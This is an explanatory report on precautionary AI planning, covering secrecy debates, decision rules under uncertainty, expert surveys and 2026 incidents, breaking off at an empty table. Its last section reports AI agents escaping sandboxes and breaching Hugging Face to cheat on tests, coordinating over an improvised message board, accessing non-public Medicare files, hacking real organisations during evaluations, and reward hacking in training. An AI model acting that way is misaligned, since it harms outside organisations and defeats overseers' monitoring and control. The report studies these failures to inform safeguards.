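# Precautions before advanced AI: openness, secret programmes and planning ahead

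## What precautionary planning is and why secrecy is at issue

Precautionary planning for advanced AI means deciding, before very capable systems exist, what companies and governments will do to keep those systems from causing serious harm. It includes rules on what developers must report, inspection by outsiders, agreements between competitors, and emergency plans that are ready for officials to use. Experts disagree about when such systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be, so planners have to choose precautions before either question is settled.

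Secrecy is an issue because planners need facts about what the newest systems can do, and a handful of companies hold most of those facts. Some of the same facts could help a competitor, a hostile government or a terrorist.

### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as good as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, though some definitions are stricter. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, requires AGI to match the best human at every cognitive task and job. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, seems to use a less demanding definition. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he said that it could eventually count as the start of AGI, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). People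 who agree about what a system can do may therefore still disagree about whether it is AGI.

GPT-6 Astra was also a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Models lose that status quickly. By mid-November the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was comparing GPT-6 Astra's successor, Astra 6.2, with Fable 5.2, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever has them can run and alter it. People who use ChatGPT send questions to OpenAI's computers and get answers back, but never receive the weights. A thief who had the weights could run the model without the safeguards its developer had added. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but with extra protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, according to *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie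 puede usarlo* (2026), from the Spanish technology site Xataka.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers intend. OpenAI shelved one version of its flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, in the autumn of 2026 after it failed on alignment. Xataka reported that, in tests, the model continued with tasks outside its remit and interacted with external services without the user's permission.

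Bad alignment becomes much more serious with loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. A 2026 incident at OpenAI was not a loss of control in this sense, because the company could still intervene. An internal system used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos para lanzarlos* (2026).

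The last term, recursive self-improvement, means using AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic's researchers already use the company's Claude models to help develop the next ones, but mostly as assistants. People still direct the work, so this is at most an early and partial form.

### Why the planning has to come first

Laws and institutions take years to build. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the United States Congress can take several years to act, while AI models went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. His company sells the technology he is describing, so measurements by outsiders are stronger evidence than his word.

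The best-known measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its staff time people on a large set of tasks, give the same tasks to models, and work out how long a task (in human time) a model can manage. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original chart. If the trend held, the length would grow eightfold each year, so a law that took two years to pass and come into force would apply to systems able to handle tasks 64 times as long as systems could manage when it was drafted.

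METR updated the chart in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did much worse on work that called for judgement. When asked to design new tests for AI systems, they produced nothing that METR's staff considered useful. Planners face a second difficulty because they need measurements of these capabilities, which are getting harder to make, according to METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

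From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR also examined Anthropic from the inside. It concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the company's own research, again with great uncertainty. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

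A third set of figures, from OpenAI, concerns how poorly anyone can foresee what a new model will do. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured on text kept out of its training. A lower value means better prediction. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8. He stressed that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, an upgraded model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another, and Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. OpenAI does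 not know what those abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

Ramez Naam disputes the steep curves in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear right answers, while real work is messy. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that the company's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or well-known forecasts would predict. This is a serious objection to any date for AGI drawn from a benchmark. It weakens the case for planning less, because the law would still take years and slower progress would give planners a better chance of finishing in time.

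A harder problem is that early rules can be bad rules. Amodei concedes that legislation written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless duties and missed the real dangers, because nobody yet knew what form these would take. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure first and binding rules later, and he now worries that governments are at least a year behind. Governments can plan early without legislating in detail. They can decide who would take charge in an emergency, and build up the expertise to judge a developer's claims, before they know which danger will come. The research organisation RAND similarly argues in *Planning and Preparedness* that the tools for a crisis have to exist long before it begins, and that some of them may be worth having even if the feared danger never appears.

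METR's work at Anthropic also shows how secrecy affects planning. An earlier Anthropic document estimated the company's acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's estimate on the same kind of index was 1.9, because METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed. Anthropic then used its right to redact the report and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the ground that confidential details could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

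### Whether, how fast and how openly

People often argue about three questions as if they were one: whether anyone should build advanced AI, how fast, and how openly.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 20-year prison terms for anyone caught developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and a Democratic congresswoman has also called for a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

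Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for regulating the speed of development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network took them to want the ability to pause if the need arose, according to Infobae. Pachocki has since proposed something more specific, that developers commit not to go below an agreed perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) assessed a simple version of this, a halt of at least a few months on training models with lower perplexity. They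 thought it would be good but less good than other pacing proposals, partly because developers could game the perplexity figure.

How openly a developer works is a separate matter from whether it builds a model and how fast. A company that keeps a finished model from the public has still built it and can still use it to build the next one. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* records an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledging that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A developer could also publish everything it learned about its models while building them as fast as its computers allowed.

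But the answers affect one another. Pachocki published OpenAI's internal perplexity figures knowing that they would show competitors where the company stood. He judged that shared safety measures justified this disclosure. Developers can hardly agree on a limit for a figure that each of them keeps secret.

### A short history of the openness debate

Around 2009, people on web forums were already arguing over whether a secret AGI project would be safer than an open one. A 2011 thread on the forum LessWrong, *Self-improving AGI*, opened with a call for a "semi-covert" international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The poster thought the public would never consent to AGI and that countries left out of the project might turn violent. Others replied that fewer people would catch mistakes in a secret project, and that teams hiding from one another could not share warnings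 about dangerous lines of research.

In its founding statement of December 2015, OpenAI (2015) encouraged its researchers to publish their papers and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. But in an email that Fortune (2024) dates to 2016, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, told its co-chair Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued it, and maintained that its mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI. In *Clopen AI*, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) drew on an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to reject both full openness and full secrecy, and proposed deciding separately how open to be about each kind of information.

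From 2024, some Americans called for a government AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2025, California and New York instead passed laws requiring AI developers to disclose certain safety information.

By the autumn of 2026 the leading companies had models that they had not released. According to the Axios report that Yeni Şafak summarised on 24 November, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed these models were too powerful to release safely, and some wanted training to stop altogether. Neither company announced a general halt to releases, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week earlier.

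### The main positions

- Supporters of full openness would publish research, code and weights alike, so that many people can look for flaws and no single group controls AGI.
- The AI Futures Project would open the facts but guard the weights: the public would know what the newest systems can do and outside scientists could study them, while terrorists could not get hold of a copy.
- Those who favour one guarded state project want a government to bring the work together behind strong security, which they expect to prevent theft and end the race between companies.
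- Another camp wants to slow development until safety work catches up, or to ban the most powerful systems outright.
- Finally, some people regard AI as an ordinary technology that will spread through real workplaces slowly enough for existing laws and regulators to adapt.

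## Choosing precautions when experts disagree about the danger

People who see AI as an ordinary technology and people who want to ban it disagree about values and also about the odds of disaster, which surveys have not settled. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody added new safeguards.

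A catastrophe in that study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Forecasters in tournaments with a far higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, have put the chance at between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. These figures describe different events, so a planner cannot simply average them, but can still decide using one of several rules.

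### Four rules and one example

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy and has a weak form and a strong one. Governments adopted the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Officials may then act on incomplete evidence, but they must still work out which measures are worth the cost. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do the risky thing. The usual example is the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998. Applied to AI, the strong form would keep developers from building a more capable model until they had shown that it was safe.

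The table illustrates the other three rules with invented numbers. Suppose advanced AI will be either mildly or severely dangerous, and a government can do nothing, impose cheap precautions or halt development. Each loss includes the harm from AI and the cost of the measure. A loss of 100 is the result of doing nothing when the danger is severe.

| Choice | Loss if the danger is mild | Loss if the danger is severe | Expected loss if severe danger has a 20% chance | Largest regret |
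|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| Cheap precautions | 2 | 60 | 13.6 | 50 |
| Halt | 30 | 10 | 26 | 30 |

To find the expected loss of a choice, the planner multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds the results. If *p* is the probability that the danger is severe, the expected loss is 100*p* for doing nothing, 2 + 58*p* for cheap precautions and 30 − 20*p* for the halt. Cheap precautions beat doing nothing when 2 + 58*p* is less than 100*p*, so when *p* is above 2/42, or about 5%. They beat the halt when 2 + 58*p* is less than 30 − 20*p*, so when *p* is below 28/78, or about 36%. Two experts who put the probability at 10% and 30% should therefore both choose cheap precautions, despite their disagreement. An expert who puts it at 50% should choose the halt.

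Minimax regret does not require probabilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a study of climate policy, defines regret as the difference between the outcome of a decision and the best possible outcome. If the danger is severe, the best choice was the halt, with a loss of 10, so a government that took cheap precautions has a regret of 50. If the danger is mild, the best choice was to do nothing, so a government that halted has a regret of 30. The planner finds the largest regret for each choice and picks the choice with the smallest, which here is the halt.

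A rule that doesn't use probabilities is useful when experts cannot agree on them, but it ignores information when they can. In the example, minimax regret favours the halt even if the chance of severe danger is only 1%, when halting has an expected loss of 29.8 and doing nothing has an expected loss of 1. The climate study combines minimax regret with averaging. It averages over uncertain numbers within each model of the climate and the economy, then uses minimax regret to compare policies across rival models when nobody can agree on their probabilities. A planner for AI could similarly use records of familiar failures to average over them, and keep minimax regret for loss of control, which has no such records.

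Minimax regret is still less cautious than the max-min rule, under which the planner takes the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), also on climate economics, warns that max-min decisions are often too conservative. The two rules give different answers if the halt's loss in the mild case is 55 instead of 30. A planner who follows max-min still halts, because the halt's worst loss is 55 and that of cheap precautions is 60. A planner who follows minimax regret switches to cheap precautions, because their largest regret is 50 and the halt's is 55.

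Robust decision-making is a method for finding a plan as well as choosing one. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, presents it as a way to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts test a proposed plan against many possible futures, identify those in which it fails badly, then revise the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does tolerably in most futures, even if it is the best choice in none of them.

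For example, the table assumes that a halt works. We could add a future in which the danger is severe and only the careful developers stop, making the loss under a halt 90. A government that could bear a loss of 60 would find cheap precautions tolerable in every future, but a halt intolerable in the new one. If it could bear only 30, cheap precautions would be intolerable whenever the danger was severe, and its best hope would be to make sure that a halt worked. The analysis replaces a dispute about the odds of disaster with a question that people can investigate: whether rivals would obey a halt, and how anyone would know. It does not show which option is best.

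At RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar argument in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They recommend that the United States aim to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many long-term options as it can, rather than try to win a race to AGI or restrict the pace of progress.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

The table treats the decision as one that a government makes once. In practice, governments learn as they go, which changes the calculation if some choices are permanent. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the example of developing wild land to show that when better information may arrive later, a reversible choice is worth more than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests.

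A company that keeps its model weights private can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. The same is true of dangerous technical details. But secrecy can also do permanent damage if it keeps outsiders from spotting a fault before people lose control of a system. Keeping options open is therefore a much stronger reason to be slow in releasing weights than to hide safety problems.

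A government can also prepare for a halt without starting one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it takes the cheap precautions and spends 1 more unit preparing a halt that it will start only after a clear warning. If the danger is severe and the warning comes in time, the halt saves 40 units. Let *q* be the chance that a severe danger gives a clear warning in time. The preparation is worthwhile when *p* × *q* × 40 is more than 1, which means *p* × *q* must be above 2.5%. If severe danger has a 20% chance, the preparation is worthwhile as long as the chance of a timely warning is more than one in eight. Someone who believes that a dangerous system would give no warning would set *q* at zero, and for that person preparation is no substitute for halting early.

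### What experts have agreed on

A planner can't tell from these rules which precautions belong in the "cheap" row, but one way to find out is to ask people who work on the problem. In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). They received 51 replies, about half from people at AI companies.

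Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2% agreed with a statement, and a majority agreed with every statement but one. Nearly all wanted companies to assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit it. Pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities scored 1.6, which is high for a measure that could cost a company a great deal.

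Support was weakest for several measures that would require companies to share information with rivals or governments. Notifying other developers before deploying a powerful model scored 0.4, the lowest of all. Letting other companies scrutinise a developer's work scored 0.7, and notifying a government before deployment scored 0.9. Academics rated the last measure at 1.5 and company employees at 0.5, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Respondents were also lukewarm, at 1.0, about treating models used internally much like released ones.

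The survey is good evidence of what this community endorsed in principle in 2023, but weak evidence of how well any of the measures work. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes to complete it, and nobody asked them what they would give up to get each measure. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording raised agreement, since it is easier to support audits in general than one that delays a particular release. A reviewer in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) added that the sample may contain too many people who already cared about safety.

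A later Delphi study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), comes closer to ranking precautions by effect. In January and February 2025, 24 experts in the United States evaluated 11 categories of law and policy as ways of making an AI catastrophe less likely. They thought incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, were the most promising. They ranked mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest.

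This seems to reverse the GovAI result, in which audits ranked near the top, but the two groups answered different questions. GovAI's respondents considered what a responsible company should do. The experts in the later study considered whether a legal measure was desirable and feasible, so they may have ranked mandatory audits low because they doubted Congress would require them, not because they doubted the value of audits. Judgements of feasibility also go out of date quickly. The experts grew more sceptical with each round and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for five to ten years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a more recent survey by Forecasting Research, reports a median forecast of a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after that survey closed,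 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This export control was not quite the kind of restriction the forecasters were considering, but it was still a strict measure.

Saeri and colleagues asked what a package of measures might achieve, though they did not rank individual ones. Their experts repeated their estimates, assuming that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The average chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to about 12% for dangerous capabilities, from 21% to about 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 16.6% to about 7% for competition between developers. Each expert may have imagined a different package, so the drop is a rough measure of confidence in moderate precautions. It does suggest that the invented table is reasonable in showing that sensible,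 affordable measures help a good deal but leave much of the danger in place.

### Looking for measures that help on many views

In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, does not want his plans to depend on who wins the arguments over whether to pause, race China, centralise development or publish everything. He looks for measures that help, or at least do little harm, according to many of the competing views. Among those, he favours the ones that get the least attention relative to the good they could do, especially in the most dangerous scenarios.

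He ends up with 11 priorities:

- Speed up research on alignment and on controlling AI systems, before AI itself speeds up AI research.
- Use independent tests and tracking of computing power to show what AI can already do.
- Agree on behaviour that would set off an emergency response, and build a way to switch systems off.
- Work out how an international slowdown would operate, so that it is ready if governments come to want one.
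- Keep any person, company or country from gaining unchecked power, and seek a bargain that shares the benefits.
- Protect frontier models from theft.
- Reduce the danger of engineered pandemics.
- Prepare for questions that would follow AGI, such as how to treat digital minds.
- Get ready to use AI for all of this work.
- Explain the risks to the public and train more people to work on them.
- Improve the list.

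Todd opposes publishing every model because he thinks it would eventually mean publishing the ability to make advanced biological weapons. He also opposes having a single leading project, which he argues could gain too much power and would leave no backup if it went wrong. Like the AI Futures Project, he would make public what models can do but guard the models themselves.

Todd's method is close to robust decision-making without the computer runs, and its weak point is the choice of whose views to include. He says he looked for agreement among the people he most respects in the field. Someone who thinks faster AI progress would save lives could see his work towards a slowdown as harmful, because a government that has a plan ready is more likely to use it. The pandemic measures pass his test more easily. They include monitoring waste water for unknown germs, stockpiling protective equipment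 and cleaning indoor air, and they would also help against natural diseases.

These measures may even come close to being the no-regret measures that RAND is looking for, which are worth taking even if the feared danger never appears. That standard is hard to meet. In the table, cheap precautions cost 2 if the danger is mild, so a government that took them would have a small regret. Real precautions can leave some regret too, because a company has to pay staff to report to a regulator, and an outside test can delay a release. Most measures that people call "no-regret" are actually low-regret. Cleaner indoor air may qualify as no-regret, if it prevents enough ordinary illness to pay for itself.

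In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) share Todd's hope of getting past polarised arguments to concrete plans. But some critics think that being cautious is a mistake.

### Objections to precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A halt to AI development, for example, could delay medical treatments, give the lead to a less careful rival, or push the work into a secret programme. A government that must prove an action safe before taking it could therefore neither halt AI development nor allow it. In Sunstein's view, people find the principle helpful only because they attend to some risks and overlook others.

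This criticism of the strong form is hard to answer, and defenders have instead narrowed the principle. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that extreme caution makes sense when three conditions all hold: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, some outcomes are unacceptable, and the decision-makers care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. AI arguably meets the first two, but the third is in dispute, since a person with an incurable disease may care a great deal about the gains. Sunstein's objection does not apply to the weak form, which asks only that measures be worth their cost, and Sunstein himself supports precautions against catastrophe.

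The objection that delay does harm is more troublesome because it applies to any rule. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that every second's delay in settling space means losing an enormous number of future lives. But he concluded that safety should come first, because a catastrophe could prevent all of those lives, whereas a delay would prevent only some. On his figures, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

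That answer depends on counting people who may never exist. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considered only people alive now. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die without some great advance in medicine. Under many of his assumptions, getting superintelligence sooner was worth a high risk of catastrophe. The best course was often to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before putting it to full use.

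Anyone who rejects the surgery comparison still has to assign some loss to delay, and in the invented table the choice of precaution depends heavily on that figure. When the halt's loss in the mild case rose from 30 to 55, the halt was no longer the minimax-regret choice. The same change extends the range in which light precautions have the lowest expected loss, from about 36% to about 51%. The objection is therefore strong against long halts but weak against reporting duties or safety tests, which take little time.

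In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to prevention itself. They argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. If governments let only a few companies have powerful models, for instance, society comes to depend on those companies, and a fault in one of their models can do damage everywhere at once. They favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Jackson also argues for resilience, but as part of a strategy for national competition.

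Resilience works well for harms that people can survive and learn from, and society has got better at dealing with fraud and computer viruses this way. It offers much less against a harm that leaves nobody able to correct the mistake. Todd describes loss of control over a sufficiently powerful system as a mistake that people can make only once, and the dispute is largely about whether such a mistake is possible. The two sides want many of the same things in the near term. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The two sides disagree about restrictions on who may build or hold powerful models.

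The people who fear the danger most raise a last objection. If planners keep only the measures that everyone can accept, those measures may be too weak to matter. The surveys give this worry some support. GovAI's respondents were least keen on telling rivals about new models, and the experts whom Romanosky and colleagues consulted preferred voluntary standards to compulsory ones. Even with pragmatic precautions, the experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five of the 24 risks, a level they say many safety frameworks would call intolerable.

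The example suggests a partial reply. Everyone who puts the chance of severe danger above about 5% should prefer cheap precautions to nothing, even if they would rather have a halt. They can therefore agree on a minimum, and those who fear more can keep arguing for stronger measures. This works only if governments do not treat the minimum as sufficient, and a government that has just passed a mild reporting law may well think it has dealt with AI.

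Even measures that experts agree on are not always used. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, some prominent incidents of the previous year were of kinds that researchers had predicted and had known for years how to mitigate. Market incentives alone had not been enough to prevent them. In those cases, carrying out a familiar precaution would have helped more than devising a stricter one.

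## What the incidents of 2026 show about avoidable errors

To learn which familiar precautions companies neglected, planners have to separate avoidable errors from bad luck. A simple test is to call a decision an obvious mistake if people could have used research published at the time to foresee the harm, avoiding it would have taken little money or effort, and the harm proved serious. The test suits single decisions better than whole incidents, because one incident can contain both an obvious mistake and a real surprise.

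### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models worked as agents, using software tools over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out, attacked part of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did so largely because they were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere.

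The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the incident for METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The public depends on OpenAI's own account of what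 happened before then.

That account includes several missed warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it, closed the gaps it knew about and let the evaluations resume. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

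Researchers had known for years that AI systems cheat when cheating earns a higher score. OpenAI had its own example from a decade earlier, an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect points and never finished the race. Few people would have predicted hundreds of agents organising a break-in, but the known tendency to cheat was enough to show that agents under test needed watching.

OpenAI could also have monitored the agents with fairly little effort. It already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run this software on these evaluations. It had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. That is a good reason to remove safeguards that block actions, but not to go without monitoring, since a monitor can alert staff without changing the test. Leaving these evaluations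 unmonitored was therefore an obvious mistake. It is harder to say whether the escape itself was avoidable, because the agents combined several flaws that nobody had found before.

### Tests with an open door

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Anthropic models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's partner Irregular had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

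The worst intrusion reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another case, a model released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed, so the companies had gone about six months without discovering the fault. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have caught it by checking the connections before the tests or watching them as they ran. These are ordinary checks, and skipping them meets all three conditions for an obvious mistake.

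In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that view after a longer investigation, concluding that the models had dismissed good evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to risk harm to complete a task. When researchers reran one model, Mythos 5, with clearer signs that its target was real, it usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

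Anthropic had reported milder forms of this behaviour in earlier models, but its checks before release gave no warning of anything so serious. Someone could have foreseen reckless behaviour in general without foreseeing how far it would go.

Other developers had similar incidents. According to Axios, Meta has said that its models also hacked real systems during testing before release, and Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* mentions disclosures by Google. These brief mentions are evidence that the problem was widespread, but they give no causes, so they don't show that Meta or Google made the same mistake as Anthropic.

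### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking for public figures on government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. When it could not get them in the normal way, it gained access to non-public files in a statistics service for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It did not reach individual patient records.

OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* gives two dates for when the company found out, July and mid-August. Even if it found out in mid-August, OpenAI waited almost four weeks. By contrast, it notified Hugging Face within about a day of linking its agents to that breach.

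The company's delay in telling the system's owner about the vulnerability was the most obvious mistake in these incidents. Preventing an agent from treating a refusal as an obstacle is a difficult alignment problem, but sending an email is easy. Any security team knows that the owner needs to know, since someone else may find the same weakness.

OpenAI has said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It also admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Emails and texts covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were also delays in Canberra.

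A company can warn the owner of an affected system at once and publish its analysis later. There is a reasonable case for taking time to investigate, since Anthropic published its July account within ten days of starting its review and had to correct both the number of incidents and its explanation of them. But those errors did little harm compared with leaving a victim uninformed.

### Training tasks that rewarded cheating

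OpenAI and Anthropic have both traced some of this behaviour to training (Fortune, 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did. If a task is flawed, the model may learn to collect the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Mills (2026) explained in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more capable models get better at this, and may bypass safety guardrails if that brings a higher score.

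OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed parts of the system they had no reason to touch, and sometimes received rewards after doing so. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, obtained the original, copied it into its answer and earned a high reward. That run contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic had been trying to fix such flaws before the summer. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on one model in February after seeing signs of reward hacking. By spring, it was producing new training environments (tasks and the software in which the model attempts them) faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty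 settings. Some flawed environments still stayed in training too long because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

To see how much harm these flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked outside companies and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model did not behave as badly before this training, nor did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause much wider misconduct, although another language model simulated the surroundings and the training used an unusually high concentration of flawed tasks. Anthropic does not claim that flawed training explains everything, and it found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

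Reward hacking was foreseeable and harmful, but preventing it was not easy. A month's freeze sets a company back in a race, and reviewers will always miss some flaws. Still, some companies do much better than others. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, found that the rate of reward hacking across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. This gap suggests that some developers have missed practical improvements, unless the models with low rates are just better at recognising a test.

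The table compares the four cases. The costs of prevention are estimates, based on what the companies already had or later did.

| Case | What people knew beforehand | What prevention would have cost | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
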